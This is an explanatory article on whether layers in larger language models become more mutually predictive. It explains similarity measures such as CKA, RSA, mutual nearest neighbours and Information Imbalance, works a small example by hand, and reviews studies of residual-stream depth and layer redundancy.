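# Do larger language models make their layers more mutually predictive?

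## What does it mean for one layer to predict another?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Each of its successive layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text. Researchers compare these lists between layers of a single network and between networks that different groups trained. Networks with different designs and training data often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, collected many findings of this kind and argued that the similarity grows as networks become larger and better at their tasks. Whether it does, and for which layers, depends a good deal on which lists researchers compare and how they score the comparison.

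### Tokens, layers and representations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the model's width. The largest model studied in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a width of 7,168.

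Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced much of the vocabulary for describing their inner workings. It describes each token as having a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream after layer 20 is the stream after layer 19 plus layer 20's output. This gives nearby layers of one model a built-in reason to resemble each other that two separate models lack.

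Models differ in depth, the number of layers they have, so comparisons between them usually use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 30 of 60 both have a relative depth of 0.5. This measure is convenient, but layers at the same relative depth in two models may not perform the same function.

A representation is the vector of a model's activations for an input at a given layer. A sentence usually has many tokens, each with its own vector, so researchers must reduce these to a single vector. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, used only the final token's vector because two tokenizers may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which prevents a one-to-one match between the models' vectors. Huh and colleagues averaged over all the tokens after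 finding that the last token gave no strong signal of agreement. Acevedo and colleagues tried the last token, the average, and all the vectors concatenated, and chose the average. These choices change the scores for the same model and text, so scores from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

With one vector per sentence, N sentences give a table with N rows and as many columns as the layer is wide. X and Y are two such tables. Every measure described below takes two tables whose rows represent the same sentences in the same order, and returns a number. The tables may have different widths.

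A model family, such as Pythia or Llama 3, is a set of models with different parameter counts but the same design, usually trained on the same or similar data. Comparing small and large models within a family helps isolate the effect of size because little else differs, whereas Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in size, data and design. Even within a family, larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, and width alone can raise some of the scores.

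All of this concerns what happens inside the models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns the activations of intermediate layers, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Two models can give the same answers even if their intermediate vectors are quite different.

### Which two layers?

The phrase "one layer predicts another" covers three experiments that have little in common beyond the arithmetic.

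In a within-model comparison, a researcher feeds N sentences to one model and records the representations at two layers, say layer 10 and layer 20. Some agreement is certain because of the residual stream, and a layer compared with itself scores perfectly, so the informative result is how quickly agreement falls as the layers get farther apart. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), uses this expected decline to test whether a measure finds neighbouring layers more alike than distant ones, as a good measure should.

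A same-meaning comparison holds the model and the layer fixed and changes the wording. Acevedo and colleagues took pairs of sentences from novels and their translations, each sentence 40 to 80 tokens long, and recorded one layer's representations of the English sentence and of its translation into, say, Italian. The two sentences share few tokens, so agreement between their representations has to come from something closer to meaning or from a trivial similarity such as punctuation. The researchers dropped the last two tokens of every sentence because these were nearly always punctuation marks, which would have made the representations look alike.

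A between-model comparison gives the same text to two models. Agreement at the lowest layers is easy to achieve, because both models start from the same words and have barely processed them. The same layers can do poorly when the test uses translations instead. Acevedo and colleagues found that the first layers of DeepSeek-V3 and of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 predict each other very well on identical English text, but that the first layers of DeepSeek-V3 are poor at predicting translations.

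Researchers also combine these designs. In one test, Acevedo and colleagues gave Hungarian sentences to DeepSeek-V3 and the English versions to Llama 3, so the model, wording and layer all differed. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model's representation of a picture with a language model's representation of its caption, so the models differed and the inputs shared only their meaning.

Whether larger models have more mutually predictive layers may depend on whether the layers being compared are in the same model or in different models. The layers of a large model could be more specialised, and so resemble one another less, while each resembles its counterpart in another large model more.

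The between-model comparison has had the most attention because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH), the claim that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become larger and more capable. Huh and colleagues reason that pictures and texts are partial records of one underlying reality, and that networks that model either kind of record well enough will end up modelling that reality. The hypothesis is about different models, and it implies nothing definite about whether the layers inside one model grow more alike.

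### Comparing every pair of inputs

Comparing two models' vectors component by component is useless, because the order of the components is an accident of training. If component 5 is large for sentences about food in one model, component 5 of another model need not be. The vectors may also have different widths. We can instead compare the inputs with each other inside each model, and then compare the results across models. For example, if sentence 3's vector is close to sentence 8's and far from sentence 40's in the first model, we can check whether the same is true in the second.

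Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. According to the review *Representational maps in the brain*, Kriegeskorte and coworkers showed the same pictures to humans and monkeys and recorded the humans with brain scans and the monkeys with electrodes in single cells. No one can pair off a point in a scan with a cell in a monkey. But each species yields a matrix of dissimilarities, one entry for every pair of pictures, and two such matrices can sit side by side. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), has passed into the study of artificial networks almost unchanged. In the version of Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, one computes the distance between every pair of inputs in X, does the same in Y, and takes the rank correlation of the two lists:

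RSA(X, Y) = ρ( D_X(i, j), D_Y(i, j) ), over all pairs i < j

Here D_X(i, j) is the distance between inputs i and j in X, and ρ is Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Wu and Khosla define distance as one minus the correlation between two vectors, but other definitions are possible. Scaling all of X by a constant factor doesn't change the score, and neither does rotating X if D_X uses straight-line distance.

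Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities in place of distances and keeps their sizes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the comparison of neural networks. In its common, linear form the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their vectors, after one has subtracted the average from each column. The products for all pairs form an N-by-N matrix for X and another for Y. CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sums the results, and divides by the matrices' own sizes so that the score runs from 0 to 1. The same number comes out of the shorter formula

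CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotation and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged. A general linear map, which might stretch one direction tenfold and squash another, changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it so. They found that networks trained from different random starting points agree in the directions along which their activations vary most, and CKA gives each direction a weight that grows with its variance.

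They supported the choice with a simple test. They trained ten networks of identical design from different starting points and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for a fitted linear map and 15.1 per cent for the best of the older correlation methods. Those were small image classifiers. On transformers, which the researchers also tested, all the measures did reasonably well and the gap was slight, so the result is a weaker argument for using CKA on language models than these figures suggest.

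The heavy weight on high-variance directions is a problem in transformers, which often have a few components with very large values. These can dominate any measure built on inner products, so Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile before comparing representations. CKA is also biased in wide models, where even unrelated representations can score well above 0.

A measure that ignores rotation discards some information about trained transformers, but it preserves how close inputs lie to one another, and the claims about convergence all concern that closeness. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues defend ignoring rotation on the ground that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and the weights to match, without changing what the model computes. That is true in theory, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that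 individual coordinates do carry special significance in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately.

### Comparing neighbours only

Both RSA and CKA give every pair of inputs a say, and nearly all pairs in a varied collection of text are unrelated. Among 1,000 sentences, if each has ten close neighbours, the neighbour relations make up about one per cent of all the ordered pairs. Huh and colleagues doubted that the other 99 per cent mattered: the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates "may not be critical", as they put it. They turned to mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN). For each input i one lists its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y, and counts the inputs on both lists:

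mKNN(X, Y) = (1/N) Σᵢ |S_X(i) ∩ S_Y(i)| / k

S_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in X, and the bars denote the size of a set. The score ranges from 0, when no input has any neighbours in common between the two representations, to 1, when every input has the same neighbours in both.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that they first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend. Their reason for preferring nearest neighbours is good in itself, but a measure adopted after another failed to show the effect needs independent support, and the choice has been disputed ever since.

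An mKNN score is hard to interpret without knowing k and N. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score rises to 1 as k approaches the size of the whole collection, however different the representations are, because every item becomes a neighbour of every other. Two unrelated representations share a fraction k/(N − 1) of their neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captions to compare pictures and text, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. Researchers can also measure the chance score by shuffling one model's inputs.

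mKNN leaves out a great deal. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, so {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as full agreement. Distances make no difference either, near or far. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) draws attention to an awkward consequence: in the idealised analysis behind the PRH, models converge to the same similarities between inputs, which implies the same distances, and a perfect mKNN score would not establish that. The measure is strict in another way. If an input's tenth-nearest neighbour in X is its eleventh-nearest in Y, that neighbour counts as a miss, exactly as if it had landed at the far end of the collection. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that this is why mKNN values tend to look low even where other measures report clear agreement.

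Two representations can agree closely on local neighbourhoods but little on the overall arrangement, or the reverse. Wu and Khosla showed this with a toy case of 20 points in five clusters. When they moved the clusters but kept the arrangement inside each one, ordinary RSA fell to 0.14, while their version of RSA restricted to nearest neighbours stayed at 1.00. When they left the clusters in place and shuffled the points within each one, ordinary RSA was 0.93 and the restricted version, with one neighbour, was −0.16. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separately distinguishes relational structure (which inputs are near which) from metric geometry (how far apart they are). Under these two distinctions, mKNN is local and relational, and CKA is global and metric, so their results may both be correct even when they differ on whether larger models converge.

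### Fitting a map

There is a more literal sense of prediction. Take the vectors in Y and find the matrix B that turns them into the best possible copy of the vectors in X. The score is the share of the variance in X that the copy captures:

R²(Y→X) = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

The columns are again centred. This score depends on the direction of prediction, because predicting X from Y and predicting Y from X are different fits. Applying any invertible linear transformation to the predictor leaves the score unchanged, since B can undo it. If Y holds a feature in a direction with very little variance, a linear map can scale up that direction and use it, whereas the feature would barely affect CKA.

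This freedom can make scores misleading when the vectors are wide. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation whose width is at least the number of inputs (provided the rows are linearly independent). DeepSeek-V3's vectors have 7,168 components, while Acevedo and colleagues used only 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs. A linear map fitted and scored on those same sentences would reproduce any target, including random noise. Wu and Khosla avoid this by fitting the map on one set of sentences and scoring it on another.

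One can also restrict the map. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, so that it preserves all distances, and reports how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best rotation:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖, with Q a rotation or reflection

A good score with this restricted map is much stronger evidence that two representations have a common shape than a good score with an unrestricted map, and it is also harder to get. The basic form of the map requires the two representations to have equal width. To ignore differences in scale, a researcher has to rescale both to a common size first.

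### Why "mutual" needs a direction

CKA, RSA, mKNN and Procrustes are symmetric, so each gives one number for a pair of representations. But two layers X and Y are mutually predictive if X predicts Y and Y predicts X, and sometimes only one of these is true.

The standard example of one-way prediction is the parabola y = x². Knowing x is enough to work out y, but knowing that y is 4 doesn't tell us whether x was 2 or −2. The same asymmetry appears when we compare neighbours. Inputs that are close in x, such as 2 and 2.1, are also close in y, at 4 and 4.41, but inputs at x = 2 and x = −2.1 have those same y-values and are 4.1 apart in x. A linear map would miss this asymmetry, even though it has a direction, because if the values of x are spread evenly around zero, the best straight line is flat and R² is 0 both ways.

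Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is also unsuitable. It is symmetric by definition. More seriously, Kornblith and colleagues note that if every layer of a network is invertible, any two layers have the same mutual information, equal to all the information in the input. A layer could scramble its inputs beyond recognition without changing the mutual information, as long as the scrambling could in principle be reversed. Prediction in the sense that matters here requires only that closeness in one representation be a usable guide to closeness in the other.

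Information Imbalance (II) measures this, in each direction separately. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, devised it for data in general; one of their uses was to pick about ten informative descriptors of a material out of more than 300. To compute II from X to Y, take an input i and find its nearest neighbour in X. Then go to Y, list all the other inputs by their distance from i, and see how far down the list that neighbour comes. If it comes first, its rank is 1; if last, N − 1. Average the ranks over all inputs and rescale:

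II(X→Y) = 2/(N − 1) · (1/N) Σᵢ r_Y(i, j*(i))

where j*(i) is the nearest neighbour of i in X, and r_Y(i, j) is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in Y. Low values mean good prediction, the opposite of the convention for CKA and mKNN, and this trips up many a reader of the graphs. If X predicts Y well, the ranks are small and II is near 0. If X reveals nothing about Y, the neighbour lands anywhere on the list, halfway down on average, and II is near 1. (Glielmo and colleagues divided by N where Acevedo and colleagues divide by N − 1, which matters only for tiny samples.)

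Because II depends on ranks, it does not change when all distances are scaled by the same factor, and with Euclidean distances it does not change under rotation. It can also capture curved relationships that a linear fit misses. II uses only each input's nearest neighbour in X, but it uses the full ranking in Y. A neighbour ranked 12th in Y raises II slightly and one ranked 900th raises it a lot, whereas mKNN with k = 10 counts both as misses.

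With two numbers, we can distinguish cases that a single score would conflate. Glielmo and colleagues list four. If both values are near 0, the representations are equivalent as far as neighbours go. If both are near 1, the representations are independent. If one is low and the other high, one representation contains the other. If both lie in between and are about equal, the representations share some information, but each also has some that the other lacks. They demonstrated this on points scattered in three dimensions with very little spread along z. The pair (x, y) came out as equivalent to the full triple, x alone as contained in the triple, and x and y as independent. With four equally spread dimensions, two triples that had two dimensions in common came out as sharing information symmetrically. Strictly, only equivalence is full mutual predictability, but people use the term as a matter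 of degree. Here too, two layers are mutually predictive when both values are low, and more so the lower they are.

Acevedo and colleagues used artificial data with a known answer to test whether II finds the right direction. They drew 2,500 vectors X with ten random components each and made Y by applying a matrix to X and adding noise. The matrices ranged from rank 1, which maps the ten dimensions of X onto a single line, to full rank, which preserves them all. Since Y is a degraded copy of X, X should predict Y better than Y predicts X. As expected, II(X→Y) was clearly lower than II(Y→X). CKA, RSA and mKNN tracked the overall loss of agreement as the rank fell, but only II showed which side was more informative.

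A symmetric measure could not have passed this test, because it gives the same number in both directions. The test is still useful because II identified the correct direction by a clear margin, even though its formula has no term for rank or noise. Acevedo and colleagues did not include a fitted linear map in the comparison. Such a map can also give different results in the two directions, and it should have done well on data generated by a linear process.

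In a test more relevant to large models, Acevedo and colleagues compared a random vector with a shorter vector that kept only some of its components, first with 100 components and then with 100,000. At 100,000, CKA came close to its maximum once the two vectors shared even a small fraction of their components, so it could hardly distinguish slight overlap from near identity. II and mKNN, which are based on ranks and neighbours, could still distinguish them. II was more sensitive when few components were shared, and mKNN when many were. But the gap between the two directions of II, which was clear at 100 components, became small at 100,000. If two very wide layers show no imbalance, they may be equally informative, or their width may have hidden the difference.

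### Four inputs by hand

A small example that can be checked by hand shows how these measures behave. Four inputs, A, B, C and D, are each represented by a single number. These numbers are 0, 1, 3 and 7 in X, and 0, 1, 3 and 4.5 in Y. Only D differs, and it is closer to the others in Y.

That move changes C's nearest neighbour from B to D. In X, B is 2 away from C and D is 4 away. In Y, D is 1.5 away. The other three inputs keep the same nearest neighbours.

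| Input | Nearest in X | Rank of that input in Y | Nearest in Y | Rank of that input in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| C | B | 2 | D | 3 |
| D | C | 1 | C | 1 |

The ranks in Y add up to 5, an average of 1.25. The scaling factor 2/(N − 1) is 2/3, so II(X→Y) = 0.83. The ranks in X add up to 6, an average of 1.5, so II(Y→X) = 1.00. X predicts Y better than Y predicts X. The whole difference comes from C, because its nearest neighbour in X is its second nearest in Y, while its nearest neighbour in Y is its farthest in X.

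With four inputs, an II of 1.00 is midway between perfect prediction and chance. No rank can be lower than 1, so the lowest possible II is 2/(N − 1), or 0.67 for four inputs. Chance gives an average rank of N/2 and hence an II of N/(N − 1), or 1.33. An II of 0.83 is therefore closer to perfect than to chance. As N grows, the lowest possible II approaches 0 and the chance value approaches 1. With the 2,500 points of the artificial test, they are 0.0008 and 1.0004, so the scale can be read as running from 0 to 1.

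For mKNN with k = 1, A, B and D keep their nearest neighbour and C does not, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75 in either direction. With k = 2 it is 0.875, because C still has B among its two nearest neighbours, and with k = 3 it is 1, as it would be for any four points. Linear CKA and R² for a linear map in either direction are both 0.94, because with one component on each side they reduce to the squared correlation. RSA with plain distances gives 0.83, which matches II(X→Y) only by coincidence.

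So the same four points have a similarity of 0.75, 0.83 or 0.94, depending on the measure. Similarity measures also give conflicting results on real models. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues compared eleven language models of about 7 billion parameters on a test of common-sense reasoning, using four measures that all ignore rotation and scale. The average correlation between the measures' rankings of the model pairs was only 0.35. On programming problems, with two more models in the set, it was 0.65. One model, Falcon, stood out as unlike the others by two of the measures but not by the other two.

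The *ReSi* benchmark put 24 similarity measures through six tests in which the right answer was known or at least highly plausible, such as telling networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random labels. No measure did best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The language result comes from three models, none above 1.7 billion parameters, and mostly from their final layer, so it is weak evidence for preferring CKA in models hundreds of times larger. A rise in similarity with model size is more credible when it appears under measures that ignore different aspects of the representations.

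## Do the layers within one model become more alike as models grow?

Neighbouring layers become more alike in larger models, at least in the families researchers have checked. It is harder to say what this means, because a deeper model spreads its changes over more layers. Each layer then makes a smaller change, which alone would make neighbours look more alike, even if every layer did something useful.

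### Blocks of similar layers

The pattern first drew attention in image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare the layers of networks of many widths and depths. Once a network was wide or deep enough relative to its training data, many consecutive layers scored as nearly identical to one another. The paper calls this block structure.

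The blocks reflected one dominant direction of variation in the activations, the first principal component, which persisted through many layers. CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, so one such direction can push the score close to 1 even if the layers differ in other directions. Separately trained networks shared other learned features, particularly at matching relative depths, but their blocks differed. Layers can therefore become more alike within one network without becoming more like another network's layers.

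Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, shows a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) computed CKA between its layers and found that similarity falls gradually with distance. The layers also form three blocks: the first three layers, the final layer alone, and all the layers between them. Similarity is relatively high within blocks and relatively low between them. The very large components common in transformers could also be producing a dominant direction here. The first block has three layers in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models but two in Pythia-2.8B, so its length does not grow with model size.

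### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, compared neighbouring layers in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each token, they computed the cosine of the angle between the residual stream vectors after one layer and after the next. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers first subtracted each layer's average vector, because a large component common to all tokens would make any two layers look alike. Averaged over 10 million tokens, the cosine between neighbouring layers rose with model size, as they had expected.

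They then asked whether layers also use the same features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a long learned list. Researchers use it because single latents are often easier to interpret than single components of the vector. Researchers normally train one autoencoder per layer, but Lawson and colleagues trained a single one on all of a model's layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. In their standard setting, the list had 64 times as many latents as the vector had components, and at most 32 could be active at a time. If two layers represent things in the same way, the same latents should be active at both.

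To measure this, they recorded the layers at which each latent was active and computed the variance of the layer number. They then divided the average variance for a single latent by the variance for all latents pooled. A ratio of 0 would mean that every latent is active at only one layer, and a ratio of 1 would mean that each latent is spread over the layers as widely as the pooled latents. The ratios ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 and generally increased with model size.

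However, a latent was usually active at only one layer for any given token. It might be active at layer 5 for one token and at layer 12 for another. The variance for one latent and one token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the latent's variance over all tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward, but this mostly did not happen.

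One possible explanation was that the layers hold the same content in slightly different coordinates. The paper tested this with a tuned lens, a set of fitted linear maps that translate each layer's vector into the coordinates of the final layer. Translation should have made latents more widely shared, but over many tokens it made them less so. The ratio fell and stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 at every list length tested. For single tokens, the spread rose somewhat. Perhaps different layers had been using the same direction for different content, which would look like sharing until translation separated them. The test covered only the three smallest models, up to 410 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether the rise with size would remain after translation.

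The same study gives a more direct indication of how much the layers of a small model differ. An autoencoder trained only on the first layer of Pythia-70M left 7 per cent of the variance unexplained on that layer, 38 per cent on the next and 68 per cent on the fifth. In Pythia-410M, the autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5 differed sharply, which suggests that even neighbouring layers can need different sets of features.

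### Smaller steps

Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Pythia-2.8B has 32. That difference matters because of how the residual stream works. Let h be the stream before a layer and u the update that the layer adds. If u is orthogonal to h and e times as long, then

cos(h, h + u) = 1 / √(1 + e²)

An update 0.3 times as long as the stream gives a cosine of 0.958. One 0.1 times as long gives 0.995.

Suppose a model has 30 layers, and each adds an update to the residual stream that is 0.3 times the stream's size and orthogonal to everything already in it. The cosine similarity is 0.958 between neighbouring layers and 0.27 between the start and end of the stream. If the same total change is spread evenly over 90 layers, each update shrinks to about 0.17 times the stream's size. The similarity between neighbours rises to 0.986, while the similarity between start and end remains 0.27. Neighbouring layers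 are more alike in the deeper model, even though no layer repeats another's update.

Real models behave somewhat like this. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports high cosine similarity between adjacent layers in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but the differences accumulate until the final layer has low similarity to the early ones. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a study of thirteen models, however, reports that early and late layers resemble each other, and in Qwen2.5-7B it groups the first three layers with the last three. So adjacent layers seem fairly consistently similar, while the similarity between early and late layers varies with the model or the measure.

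Updates may also shrink relative to the stream in later layers, because most current models normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that in an untrained model this gives every layer's output the same expected length, while the stream keeps growing. If the updates are all orthogonal and the stream starts out as long as one update, the eighth layer's update is 0.35 times as long as the stream and the eightieth's is 0.11 times as long. The cosine between the stream before and after the layer is then 0.943 for the eighth layer and 0.994 for the eightieth. Training could offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights.

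A high cosine is therefore poor evidence that a layer does nothing. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes layers as "idle" where the cosine between neighbours exceeds 0.95, on the grounds that they add little new information. But by the formula above, a layer can add an orthogonal update about a third as long as the residual stream and still leave the cosine at 0.95.

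The assumption that updates are orthogonal is a simplification. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the updates of adjacent layers partly oppose each other in five of the seven model families it tested, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and persisted across model sizes. *Loop-μP* (2026) found that early layers made positively related updates in trained models of 12, 24 and 48 layers, but that the relation weakened with distance and became negative for the last layers. The two results differ on the early layers, but both show that the updates are not independent.

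Opposing updates can make layers look more alike. Suppose two successive updates are each 0.3 times as long as the original stream and orthogonal to it. If the updates are also orthogonal to each other, the stream after both updates has a cosine of 0.92 with the original. If they have a cosine of −0.2 with each other, that figure rises to 0.93, because the second update cancels part of the first.

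### What the later layers contribute

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of the layers' updates relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten grade-school mathematics problems. The relative size was fairly consistent through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. Through much of the first half, the updates tended to have a negative cosine with the stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing features. From the middle onwards the cosine was positive, which they interpret as strengthening features already there.

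The similarity of neighbouring layers would barely change with this change of direction. If the update is 0.3 times as long as the stream, the layers before and after it have a cosine similarity of 0.954 when the cosine between update and stream is −0.2, and 0.964 when it is +0.2.

Their other main test was to skip a layer. They ran a prompt through the model, ran it again with layer s left out, and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

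change(s, l) = ‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

Here u_l is layer l's normal update and ū_l is its update when layer s is skipped. The measure is the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that rare but strong dependences still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half disturbed many later layers. Skipping one in the second half disturbed later layers much less, but it changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much.

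They also skipped layers for the early part of a text and measured the effect only on the tokens that followed. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect, except for some layers near the very top. The later layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction, largely independently of one another, rather than compute results that later tokens use. To check this, Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to intermediate layers, and found that the intermediate predictions began to approach the final one about halfway through the model.

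Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these tests on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model passes from building up features to refining its prediction, and located it in three ways. One is the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens: the layer where the gap between the intermediate and final predictions has fallen below half its maximum (the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), and the layer where the five likeliest tokens first overlap by more than 0.3 with the final five. For the instruction-tuned models on grade-school mathematics, Hu and colleagues report these values as fractions of total depth:

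| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Gap halved | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Under the cosine criterion, the fraction of layers after the turning point hardly changes with model size. Their number grows from 7 in the smallest model to 17 in the largest because the larger models have more layers. Under the logit lens, predictions settle somewhat later in the larger models than in the smallest. Depth alone does not explain this, since the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers.

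I would not rely heavily on any single value, because Hu and colleagues call the measures somewhat unstable. One measure of effective depth was 0.07 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the mathematics problems but 0.89 on a harder set.

Neither study found that models do more of their computation in deeper layers on harder problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), however, found that on a relational reasoning task, models with less constrained training used more layers to integrate information and reached plausible predictions earlier on easier cases. How much of its depth a model uses may therefore depend on its training as well as its size.

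The clearest trend with size comes from protein models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids much as language models are trained on words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) covers models from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. Even in the smallest, skipping later layers had a relatively weak effect on the rest of the computation, and this pattern strengthened with scale. At 15 billion parameters, skipping a large fraction of the layers in the second half made little difference to the layers after them. These layers were also highly similar to one another. One model family, ESM3, followed the pattern less closely. It is uncertain whether text models would show so clean a trend over the same size range.

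### Keeping deep layers distinct

In all these comparisons, the larger models are mostly deeper too. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated size from depth by training models of about 400 million parameters with anywhere from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. It also compared ten ways of connecting or normalising the layers.

With the standard residual stream, the deeper layers had increasingly similar representations, and the loss (prediction error on unseen text) rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones that the model learns to mix, and full attention residuals give each layer a learned weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. With both of these alternatives, the representations kept changing from layer to layer in an uneven, layer-specific way, and the loss fell with depth, from 2.729 to 2.699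 for hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 for full attention residuals.

Wang and colleagues then tested the last three-quarters of the layers in the 32-layer models. When they skipped a layer, as Csordás and colleagues had done, the later layer's update changed by more than 45 per cent for about 1 per cent of layer pairs in the standard design, 7 per cent with hyper-connections and 16 per cent with full attention residuals. When they swapped two layers, the loss changed by more than 15 per cent for about 8 per cent of pairs in the standard design, 35 per cent with hyper-connections and 46 per cent with full attention residuals.

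The similarity of deep layers is therefore partly a product of the standard design, and it can differ greatly between models of the same size. Large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, so what holds for Pythia or Llama may not hold for them. The pattern may not simply reverse either, since a constrained version of hyper-connections did best at 24 layers and did not improve consistently with more. Even though its layers were more distinct, the model with hyper-connections usually lost only a little accuracy on a set of science questions when a single late layer was removed, much like the standard model.

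### Alike, redundant or predictable

A layer is redundant if the model can do without it. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, compared similarity with redundancy directly in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. They removed runs of two to four layers and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. In Pythia, removing runs of similar layers usually raised perplexity relatively little. This did not hold in Amber-7B, where removing the two-layer run with the highest CKA similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the run with the lowest raised it only to 26.9.

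They also measured how far one layer's computation depends on another's. If g_i(h) is the update that layer i makes to a stream h, the dependence of a later layer j on layer i is

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

Kim and Lim measured how much layer j depends on layer i by taking the difference that layer i's update makes to what layer j adds, and dividing its length by the length of layer j's actual update. In all seven models, pairs of more similar layers, as measured by CKA, tended to show weaker dependence, though the tendency was slight in some models (rank correlations ranged from −0.19 to −0.66).

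In their Pythia results, the average dependence between adjacent layers was lower in models with more layers. Before training, it was 0.43 in the 1B model, which has 16 layers, 0.35 in the 410M and 1.4B models, which have 24, and 0.30 in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which have 32. After 134 billion tokens of training, it had risen to 0.69 in the 16-layer model, 0.62 and 0.58 in the 24-layer models, and 0.55 and 0.54 in the 32-layer models. Depth explains these differences better than parameter count does, since the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and nearly the same dependence. This fits the smaller-steps explanation, because a small update from one layer has little effect on what the next layer does.

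Layers can even be useful because they are alike. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests this is probably because layers with similar functions average out one another's errors.

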